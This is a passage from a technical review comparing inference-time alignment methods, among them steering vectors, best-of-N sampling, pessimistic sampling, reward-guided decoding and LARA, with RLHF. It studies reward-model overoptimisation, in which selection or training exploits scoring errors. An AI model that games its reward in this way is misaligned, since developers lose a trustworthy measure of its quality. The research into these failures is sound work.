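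An aligned model should refuse to help with a poisoning but explain which household chemicals are dangerous. A single fixed vector is badly suited to separating these requests. If they produce activations h₁ and h₂, steering with a vector w at strength α changes them to h₁ + αw and h₂ + αw, so the difference between them stays the same. Later layers may still respond differently to the two requests, but the vector adds no information about which one is harmful. Steering strongly enough to make the model refuse the first request may therefore make it refuse the second as well.

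A fixed vector can also have very different effects on inputs that seem alike. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Tan and colleagues in which a vector strongly shifted the model's behavior as intended on some inputs, had no effect on others, and shifted it in the opposite direction on some. Vectors also often transferred poorly to slightly reworded prompts.

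Conditional steering tries to solve this by making the push depend on the input:

h ← h + α · g(h) · w

The function g(h) measures whether the condition for steering holds. It can be a switch that is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for any other, or it can vary smoothly. A switch avoids most of the side effects because it doesn't steer the model on ordinary requests, but the result depends on how well it detects the condition. If it misses a dangerous request, the model answers as it would without steering.

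Heyman and Vandeputte's work shows why one strength for every token is a crude imitation of a prompt. They compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without an instruction, for example an instruction to flatter the user. The instruction changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They therefore let the strength vary, using

g(h) = max(0, h · v + b)

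where v and b are learned. With v = (1, 0) and b = −4, an activation of (3, 2) gives zero and receives no push, while (6, 1) gives 2. They trained these values, along with the steering vector, on the model's own answers to prompts with the instruction, and could use a judge to discard answers that did not follow it or made no sense.

Adapting the steering to each input seems to help, though the benefit can be small. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B on mathematics and commonsense questions, and reached an average accuracy of 84.0%. Using the same strength everywhere lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and using a fixed vector lowered it by 1.9 points. These questions all call for the same behaviour, answering correctly, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can learn when to refuse.

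## Best-of-N: sampling many answers and keeping the best

Best-of-N samples N answers from a model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Unlike prompts, contrasted logits and steering vectors, it doesn't change how the model writes each answer.

Best-of-N uses the same trained reward model as RLHF, so it needs just as much preference data. This also makes it the most controlled comparison with RLHF in the field, because a researcher can keep the reward model the same and change only the procedure.

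### How far selection moves the output

In their work on training models for use with sampling, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, give the probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer y:

(P + p)^N − P^N

Here p is the model's probability of writing y, and P is its probability of writing something with a lower score. The first term is the chance that none of the N samples scores higher than y. The second is the chance that they all score lower, so the difference is the chance that y is selected. The table applies the formula to the three-answer example used earlier for the RLHF optimum.

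| Answer | Reward | One sample | Best of 16 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 18.5% | 0.5% |
| B | 1 | 9% | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 14.9% | 39.5% |

Best-of-16 gives C about the same probability as the RLHF optimum does with β = 1, but it cuts A to 18.5%, while the optimum leaves it at 67%. The two differ because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so every number in the table would stay the same if C's reward were 300 instead of 3.

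Researchers usually measure how far best-of-N has moved from the reference model with the expression

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie and that each has only a tiny probability. If u is the share of the model's probability on answers scoring below a given one, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N · u^(N−1), so the best answer becomes N times as likely. The KL divergence is the average log of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns, which is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

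The formula gives about 1.84 for N = 16 (2.77 − 0.94) and about 2.93 for N = 50 (3.91 − 0.98). These values are upper bounds, because real answers can repeat or tie, and choosing between identical answers changes nothing. In the three-answer example, the true KL divergence for N = 16 is 1.44. A model that always wrote the same answer would have a KL divergence of zero at any N.

Because distance grows with the logarithm of N, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with distance. Going from 1.84 to 5.9 takes 1,000 samples per prompt, and reaching 10 takes 60,000. Rare answers also require many samples, since selection can make an answer at most N times as likely. If the reference model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Setting this to one half gives N ≈ 0.693/p. An answer with a probability of one in a million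 needs about 693,000 samples for an even chance of appearing at least once, and about 4.6 million for a 99% chance.

### The first comparisons with reinforcement learning

OpenAI ran an early direct test while training GPT-3 to answer long questions using a text-based web browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They used the reward model both for PPO with a KL penalty and for best-of-64 sampling, which needed no further training of the fine-tuned model.

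People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's single answers 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. These figures don't compare the two methods directly, but if preferences follow the formula used to train reward models, best-of-64 would beat PPO about 61% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-N did better than PPO. Browsing is unpredictable, and 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and then judge what it found. PPO needs careful tuning, while best-of-N needs almost none. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward model came from the fine-tuned model and from best-of-N, so the reward model may have been more accurate on the kind of answer that best-of-N selects. Applying best-of-N to the PPO model gave little benefit over best-of-N alone, perhaps because both methods exploit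 the same errors in the reward model and because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied.

The result is strong evidence that sampling can beat one PPO run, but sampling used 64 times as much compute to generate each answer. The baseline's tuning also matters. Adjusting the length of fine-tuning and the sampling temperature closed much of the gap that Nakano and colleagues had first seen between the fine-tuned model and the PPO model.

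In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, another OpenAI team (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) then studied how true quality changes as best-of-N and PPO optimise harder against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, with six billion weights, as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models with each method.

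In both cases the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true reward:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.) Roughly, α is how fast true reward rises at the start, and β is how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. For best-of-N, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, it is 0.90 at N = 16 and 0.98 at N = 50, peaks at 1.00 near N = 150, and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. The team chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results at N = 60,000.

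Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against judging the methods' efficiency this way, since a model can drift far from its starting point in directions unrelated to reward. It is fairer to compare the methods at equal scores on the smaller reward model. There, the two gave similar results, except that reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between apparent and true reward and later reached a higher peak of true reward.

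PPO won on peak quality here, whereas best-of-64 won in WebGPT. This could be because the model here had no browser to make repeated attempts more useful, and because the team could see the true reward and so knew exactly where each curve peaked. A developer working with real users can't see that curve and may stop optimizing too early or too late.

Part of the gap between apparent and true reward is ordinary noise. If a reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, only half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it. A reversal requires errors that grow on unusual answers. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores length highly, and selection eventually favours answers that are far too long.

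More preference data helps, though slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) repeats the experiment with a 70-billion-weight model as the true reward and finds that performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The law fits both best-of-N and direct reweighting of the model's distribution. Once K is large enough, only more data can help, and doubling performance then requires log M to grow fourfold. That means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

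### Coverage and the limit on any sampler

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this failure as a statistical problem to determine how much of it is due to best-of-N and how much would affect any method with the same reward model. In their setup, an algorithm can sample answers from the reference model and has access to their probabilities and their scores from an imperfect reward model r̂, but not to the true reward r*.

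They measure success by regret, the average true reward of some good comparison policy π* minus the average true reward of the algorithm's answers. They measure the reward model's error on a prompt by

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over answers from the reference model

The third ingredient is the coverage coefficient:

C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers from π*

If π* always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer 1% of the time, C is 100. A low C means the reference model already often writes good answers.

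Their first result is a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is some combination of true reward, reward model and comparison policy, with coverage coefficient at most C, for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

This is because ε² is an average over the reference model's answers, so large errors on rare answers barely affect it. Suppose the reward model, on a scale from 0 to 1, is wrong by a full point about an answer with a probability of 1% and right about everything else. Then ε² is only 0.01. With C = 100, the bound implies that an algorithm can lose at least 0.25 points, no matter how much computation it uses. This is a worst case, and a particular reward model might be accurate on the answers that matter.

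Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most about

C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises, because a larger set is also more likely to include a bad answer with a mistakenly high score. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 at N = 10, 0.20 at N = 100, 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.00 at N = 10,000.

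Best-of-N can actually incur the loss in the second term. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which it loses about √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For example, the reference model might give a bad answer once in a thousand attempts, and that answer might have the highest score of all. It would then appear in 1.6% of batches of 16 but 63% of batches of 1,000, and best-of-N would return it every time it appeared.

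Even at the ideal N, the worst-case regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the lower bound shrinks as ε. If ε is 0.001, these terms are 0.01 and 0.001. The gap arises because N sets both how extensively the method searches and how much it relies on the reward model, so a developer cannot increase one without the other.

### Sampling with pessimism

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It aims to draw answers with probability

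π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum of an objective like RLHF's, except that the penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily than KL divergence does.

The algorithm first samples N answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then applies rejection sampling, accepting each sample with a probability proportional to its weight, which is (r̂(y) − λ)/β or zero if that is negative. If it rejects them all, it returns one more sample unconditionally.

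In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, λ is 0.2, and the weights are zero for answer A, 8 for B and 28 for C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives B a 72% chance and C a 28% chance. C's chance stays at 28% no matter how many samples the algorithm draws, whereas best-of-1,000 would return C almost every time. The cautious method therefore limits the damage if C's high score is a mistake, but if the score is correct, it still returns the worse answer, B, most of the time.

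The regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor if β is chosen well. For any fixed β, performance cannot fall below a certain level as N increases. However, the right β depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, which nobody knows for a new prompt, so a developer still has to tune it.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem and repeatedly drew subsets. Both methods had a budget of 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method used its best β. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the unassisted model's accuracy, with reward models in order of size.

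| Model and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-N | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, pessimistic | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 samples made both models less accurate than taking a single sample, and pessimism prevented that loss. With the two strongest reward models, plain best-of-N did about as well as pessimism or better, and its ten-point lead on Mistral with ArmoRM is well outside the margin of error.

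The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept N at a very large value. They report that best-of-N performs similarly when N is well chosen, and they attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring. When the comparison policy's probability is spread over all the correct answers, no answer's probability has to be raised much more than another's, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is then close to optimal. A better reward model would therefore help most developers more than a more sophisticated sampler. The experiment has no reinforcement learning baseline, so it doesn't directly test whether either method matches RLHF.

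### Whether training escapes the same limit

Whether training can correct a reward model's errors depends on when the feedback arrives. In offline training, developers collect preference data once, then either train directly on it or fit a reward model and optimise against that. An ordinary PPO run with a fixed reward model is also offline in this sense, because it samples new answers but gets no new human feedback on them. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of answer, training will push the language model towards it, just as best-of-N selection does.

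Theoretical guarantees for offline training depend on coverage in a similar way. Huang and colleagues describe their problem as a variant of offline training, and their chi-squared penalty comes from a training method that several of them published in 2024. They also point out that with RLHF's usual KL penalty, sometimes no setting of β reaches the best achievable guarantee. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a stronger KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance.

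Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used to describe it in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of methods that train directly on preference pairs, such as DPO. The curve fit about twice as closely as a quadratic in the KL divergence.

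In online training, by contrast, people or a reliable checker judge the model's *new* answers during training. Each round corrects the reward model on the current model's answers, and the next round starts from there. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that splitting a run of total distance d into k such rounds adds β · d · log k to the final true reward. Four rounds would add about 1.39 · βd. They did not test this, and the formula must fail for very large k because log k grows without limit.

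Rounds of training also change coverage. An answer that is too rare to sample at the start can become common if the model first learns partway answers that earn increasingly better scores. With an all-or-nothing reward, there may be no such path. The model would then have to find the one-in-a-million answer by chance, just as a sampler does, unless learning from other prompts made it more likely.

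Best-of-N can benefit from part of this. A developer can collect judgements of the answers it selects and refit the reward model, and WebGPT's comparisons already included many such answers. This reduces ε where it matters most. But best-of-N cannot improve C, because the reference model never changes. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect online RLHF to outperform best-of-N on tasks the starting model can barely do.

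### When training becomes cheaper

Reinforcement learning pays once and best-of-N pays at every query. Both need the same fine-tuned model and reward model, so those costs cancel. Let T be the cost of the reinforcement learning run, g the cost of generating one answer and s the cost of scoring one. A trained model costs g per query, and best-of-N costs N(g + s). The total costs are equal after

Q = T / ((N − 1)g + Ns)

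queries.

For a rough estimate, let one unit be the compute needed to generate one answer. If the reward model is as large as the model that writes the answers, scoring an answer takes about the same amount of compute, so s is also about 1. Suppose a training run samples 250,000 answers and uses 30 units on each for generation, scoring and several weight updates. Then T is 7.5 million units.

| N | Extra units per query | Queries at which training becomes cheaper |
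|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1,070,000 |
| 16 | 31 | 242,000 |
| 64 | 127 | 59,000 |

A service with a million queries a day would pass the best-of-16 figure in about six hours, while a research group with 1,000 test prompts would use about 0.4% of the compute that training takes. The figure depends on assumed inputs. It would rise to 2.4 million queries if tuning PPO took ten runs, and would be about 412,000 if the reward model were one fifth as large.

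The calculation makes sense only if the two methods give equally good answers. It also leaves out a third option, spending the extra computation on a larger model. Nakano and colleagues found that a moderate amount of sampling was usually worthwhile. Their efficient combinations were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million weights, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion.

### Distilling best-of-N into the weights

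A developer can keep most of the benefit without sampling many answers for each query by training the model to imitate its own best answers. The simplest way is to run best-of-N on a set of training prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected answers. Ousherovitch and Tewari describe a method called BoNBoN that trains a model to approximate the best-of-N distribution with a single sample. In the earlier example, a model that perfectly copied best-of-16 would give answer C about 15% of the time with a single sample.

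Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on the best-of-N winners, avoids reinforcement learning but is no longer training-free. It can also take little compute. With 31,000 prompts, as many as InstructGPT used for PPO, best-of-16 takes about 990,000 units of compute, and one pass of fine-tuning on the winners adds about 93,000. The distilled model then uses 31 fewer units per query than best-of-16, which offsets the initial compute after about 35,000 queries, slightly more than the number of training prompts. The distilled model inherits the reward model's mistakes, and it may do worse than best-of-N on prompts unlike the ones it trained on.

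Repeating the process can multiply the effective number of samples. If a model copied best-of-16 perfectly, the best of 16 of its answers would be equivalent to the best of 256 from the original model. Five rounds would equal best-of-1,048,576, which has a 65% chance of including a one-in-a-million top answer. But a perfect copy would have to reproduce answers too rare to appear in its training samples, so in practice any such gain depends on what the model generalises from one prompt to another. Without fresh feedback, each round also increases the risk of overoptimisation.

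Ousherovitch and Tewari work in the opposite direction and train models to be better starting points for sampling. Ordinary training raises the average quality of a single answer, which tends to make answers more alike, but best-of-N benefits from variety. For reinforcement learning, they multiply each answer's effect on the weights by N · P^(N−1), where P is again the probability of a lower-scoring answer. With N = 16, this factor is 13.8 for an answer that beats 99% of the others and 0.0005 for one that beats half of them.

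They tried a related weighting in supervised fine-tuning, with Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. The chance that at least one of 64 answers was correct rose from 59.8% to 67.6%, while single-answer accuracy fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. The 64-answer figures assume that something can pick out the correct answer, which a real reward model does imperfectly. Still, the results suggest that a model tuned to give a single answer can be the wrong one for best-of-N. This fits WebGPT's finding that best-of-N gained little from PPO.

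### Unknown rewards and circular preferences

Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when preference data is enough to learn one. They assume that each answer is either good or bad, and that the reference model gives a good answer with probability at least γ. Drawing (1/γ) · log(1/δ) samples then yields at least one good answer with probability at least 1 − δ. If γ is 10%, for example, 30 samples give a 95% chance. The remaining problem is learning to recognise a good answer among the samples.

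Their answer depends on a quantity they call the alignment dimension. The dimension is at least d if there are d cases, each with a prompt and two answers, such that for every way of picking one answer per case, some candidate reward function rates the picked answers good and the others bad. Suppose every candidate rates an answer good if it is shorter than some unknown limit. The shorter answer is then always the safe choice, so no data is needed, and the dimension is 0. If the candidates also include rules that favour answers longer than some limit, either answer in a single case could be the only good one, and the dimension is 1.

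Hanneke and colleagues prove that sampling plus preference data can succeed if and only if this dimension is finite. Their algorithm learns to compare two answers and runs a tournament among the samples. The theorem assumes noise-free labels, and it establishes when learning is possible without showing whether 10,000 comparisons would be enough for a chat assistant.

Sometimes no reward function can match a group's majority preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single score would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Best-of-N then has no sensible winner to return, and RLHF with an ordinary reward model has the same problem.

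Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the reward model with a preference model that compares two answers at a time. Their method, Best-of-Nash, samples N answers and compares every pair, which takes 120 comparisons for N = 16 and 1,225 for N = 50. It then picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no sampled answer would beat the pick more than half the time, according to the preference model. For the three people above, each answer has a one-third chance of being picked.

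Hosseini and colleagues prove that the method's shortfall is at most proportional to the preference model's error times a coverage coefficient, and they prove a lower bound of the same form for any algorithm. The coefficient is the largest over all policies, which equals one divided by the probability of the reference model's rarest answer. That number is extremely large for paragraphs of free text, so the guarantee is informative only when there are few possible answers. In experiments, however, they report that Best-of-Nash and a faster variant clearly improved on a supervised fine-tuned model on three preference datasets, and matched the win rate of a model fine-tuned on preferences on one of them, TLDR.

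## Reward-guided decoding: scoring the answer while it is written

Best-of-N scores only complete answers, so it cannot correct one that starts badly. Reward-guided decoding scores the text as the model writes it and uses the scores to adjust the next token's probabilities. In principle, this can produce answers that best-of-N would almost never find. Suppose a good answer needs the right choice at 20 points, and the model makes each choice correctly half the time. Only about one sample in a million gets all 20 right. If a scorer could identify the right token at each point, the model would write a good answer in a single pass, but the scorer would have to identify it from unfinished text.

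### The exact rule

The aim is to sample from π*, the RLHF optimum, one token at a time. Let s be the prompt plus the answer so far, and let v be a candidate for the next token. Under π*, the probability of v is the total probability of all answers that begin with s and then v, divided by the total probability of all answers that begin with s. When we substitute the formula for π*, the sum Z(x) appears in both totals and cancels, which leaves

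π*(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · V(s, v) / V(s)

V(s) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer from s, and V(s, v) is the same average after adding the token v. Dividing by V(s) only makes the probabilities add up to one. So the rule multiplies each token's probability under the reference model by the average exponentiated reward of its continuations.

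Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to mix bleach and vinegar, which releases toxic chlorine gas. The model has four possible two-word answers, and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, never" | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 |
| "No problem" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |
| "Absolutely not" | 0.45 | 2 | 3.325 |
| "Absolutely fine" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 |

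Each first word has a probability of 50%. After "No", the model finishes with the right answer 40% of the time, so V is 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 1, or 3.56. After "Absolutely", it does so 90% of the time, so V is 6.75. The exact rule therefore raises the probability of "Absolutely" to 65%.

A reward model built for finished answers would score each first word as if it were the whole answer. "No" is a correct answer to the question and "Absolutely" is a dangerous one, so suppose it scores them 2 and 0. Guidance by those scores raises the probability of "No" to 88%, when it should lower it. The second step partly corrects this, because the answer is then complete and the scores are right. Overall, the model gives a dangerous answer 15% of the time, compared with 7% under the exact rule and 35% with no guidance.

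### ARGS: an ordinary reward model applied to fragments

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes the procedure. At each step, ARGS takes the k tokens the model considers most likely, attaches each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the result. It multiplies each score by a weight w, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Typical settings are k = 25 and w between 0.5 and 1.

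ARGS needs no training beyond the reward model, but each answer takes a lot of computation. With k = 25, a 300-token answer requires 7,500 scorings, compared with 16 for best-of-16. The gap shrinks if the software stores the reward model's computations for the text so far, because each new scoring then processes only one token. If the reward model is as large as the model generating the answer, ARGS would then take about 26 times as much computation as unguided decoding, roughly the same as best-of-13.

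Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. That percentage means little, because adding a constant to every reward would change it without changing any preference. GPT-4 preferred the ARGS answer to the unguided one, or called a tie, 64.33% of the time. Neither figure compares ARGS with a model trained by PPO or DPO.

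Later tests show the effect of scoring fragments. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran ARGS and best-of-64 on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench for *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers, then the average reward of the finished answers.

| Model | Unguided | Best-of-64 | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, base | 66.0 / −12.4 | 43.9 / −7.2 | 26.0 / −8.8 |
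| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 50.8 / −12.0 | 28.3 / −6.1 | 22.5 / −8.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, base | 14.4 / −8.1 | 8.9 / −4.3 | 8.3 / −5.4 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.8 / −2.4 | 0.8 / −1.6 | 0.2 / −5.0 |

ARGS gave fewer harmful answers than best-of-64 but earned lower rewards. On the instruction-tuned model, it lowered the reward from −2.4 to −5.0, even though the reward model that scored the answers had also guided the choice of every token. This suggests that the reward model scored unfinished answers inaccurately. Yuan and colleagues' own method, SEA, avoids this problem by using the reward model's gradient to revise every position of a complete draft at once, so the reward model only scores complete drafts.

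### Training a scorer for unfinished answers

The obvious remedy is to train a scorer on unfinished text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) does this by cutting the answers in a preference dataset into fragments and giving each fragment the label of the full answer it came from. This method, PARGS, needs no new data, but the labels can be misleading. In the bleach example, "Absolutely" seems to be the better opening when "Absolutely not" beats "No problem", but the worse one when "No, never" beats "Absolutely fine".

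*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead trains a value function, which predicts from an unfinished answer the reward the finished one will earn. In the simpler version, the base model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict each final score from every point in the answer. Another version adapts DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its training target for an unfinished answer is the average of the value function's own estimates for each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The reward model supplies the target only for finished answers. This version can learn from stored answers that the base model did not write, but it still needs the base model's probabilities.

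For the bleach question, the value function would learn 0.8 for "No" and 1.8 for "Absolutely", which correctly favours "Absolutely". But an expected reward differs from V, the average of the *exponentiated* reward. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to a reward of 3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 1 and 0.75, which favour the first token. With β = 1, the values of V are 2.72 and 5.77, which favour the second. The exact rule can favour the riskier token because it will also steer the later tokens towards the reward of 3.

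*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) describes a value function that scores every token in the vocabulary in a single pass, so guidance adds one pass per generated token instead of 25 or more.

### GenARM: a reward for each token

*GenARM* (2024) uses a second language model as the reward model. As *PARM* (2025) explains, the reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that this model assigns to the answer's tokens. Developers train the model on preference pairs so that preferred answers get higher rewards. Because the reward is a sum over tokens, each token's share can be computed as soon as the token is a candidate.

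During generation, guided decoding multiplies the main model's probability for each token by the second model's probability raised to the power 1/β. If the main model gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4, the second model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and β = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32. Dividing each product by their sum gives guided probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73.

A score of this kind could in principle reproduce the exact rule, because V(s, v) depends only on the text so far and the candidate token. But training on preferences between whole answers does not guarantee that the model learns the right score. This training also needs the same kind of data as RLHF, and the second model has to run once for every token.

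The method is more attractive when users want different things. *UniARM* (2026) describes how GenARM can combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, with weights chosen at the time of use. This takes one extra pass for each goal. *PARM* puts the goals into a single reward model whose parameters change with the weights, so it needs only one extra pass.

### ETS: sampling the continuations

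Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, estimate V by sampling instead of training a scorer. They divide an answer into blocks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens. For each block, the model writes M candidates, then completes the answer from each candidate K times. ETS averages exp(r/β) over the K completions and picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to that average. With a single block and a very small β, the procedure reduces to best-of-N.

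Li and colleagues prove that the output approaches π* as M and K increase. The error falls with the square root of each, so halving it takes about four times as many candidates and four times as many endings.

Their experiments set the reward by majority vote, so an ending gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer among the samples, and 0 if it doesn't. They set β to 0.1, so a match multiplies an ending's weight by exp(10), or about 22,026. One of their examples asks for the profit on a renovated house. For the first block, one candidate had two matching endings out of three, which gave it an average weight of 14,685. Another had one matching ending and an average of 7,343, and the other three had none and an average of 1 each. The leading candidate therefore had a two-thirds chance of being selected.

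With I blocks, ETS generates up to M(1 + (I − 1)K/2) times as many tokens as a single answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Li and colleagues used M = 10, K = 3 and I = 8, which gives at most 115 times as many tokens. The running time was only about ten times that of a single answer, because the graphics processors generated many endings in parallel and most answers ended early. A busy service would have less spare capacity for parallel generation.

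They compared ETS with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used to train models to reason. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0 | 89.4 | 34.3 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 1× |
| Best-of-N | 65.2 | 94.1 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 5.2× |
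| ETS | 72.4 | 94.2 | 38.4 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 7.4× |
| ETS, endings by a smaller model | 66.2 | 91.8 | 38.9 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 5.3× |
| GRPO | 69.2 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 1× |

ETS has a higher average than GRPO, but three features of the comparison favour ETS. Li and colleagues report the best accuracy ETS reached within a time limit, after choosing M, K and the sampling temperature separately for each test. They trained GRPO for only 205 steps, on mathematics problems alone, so it had no direct training in science or programming. They also capped answers at 512 tokens, the only one of the three caps they tried at which ETS beats GRPO on MATH500. GRPO leads by 56.0 to 55.6 with 256 tokens and by 77.0 to 76.8 with 1,024. These gaps are one or two problems, so the two methods are best described as level on mathematics.

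In the fourth row of the table, Qwen3-1.7B writes the endings to save time. The smaller model's probabilities for endings differ from the larger model's, so ETS weights each ending by the larger model's probability for it divided by the smaller model's. An ending that the smaller model is twice as likely to write counts half as much. This version lost most of ETS's lead in the table. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition with much longer answers, it scored 22.4, ahead of GRPO (21.6) and standard ETS (18.5), because the time saved allowed many more samples.

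The same paper compares ETS with preference training on LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens in stages. ETS averaged 51.0 on the four tests, and the preference-trained LLaDA 1.5 averaged 46.4. But the starting model averaged 46.7, so preference training did not help on these tests, and ETS's higher score is weak evidence that it can match preference training. ETS also took about 31 times as long.

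ETS depends heavily on the quality of its reward. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B scores 89.4 unaided, ETS scored 94.2 with the majority vote as its reward and 97.6 with the true answers. With the model's own confidence as the reward, it scored 88.7, which is worse than no guidance. A vote works when many samples can reach the same number, but not for an essay or a sensitive personal question, where ETS would need a trained reward model.

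### LARA and the comparison with Safe-RLHF

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compared guided decoding with training on helpfulness and harmlessness. Unusually, every method started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same preference dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on Alpaca, a set of example answers, and used the human judgements in BeaverTails to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

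The trained baseline, Safe-RLHF, uses reinforcement learning to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit τ. LARA brings the same trade-off to decoding by scoring each answer with

r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is the price of harm. If λ is too low, the answers break the limit, and if it is too high, they give up helpfulness for no good reason. Raising λ can only lower the average cost of the best achievable policy, so a simple binary search finds the right value. Chittepu and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled answers each. As a precaution against unfamiliar prompts, they repeated it on 10,000 random resamplings of that data and used a value near the top of the range, which took about two minutes.

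The table shows the results for best-of-20 with different limits on Llama. Lower costs are safer.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | |

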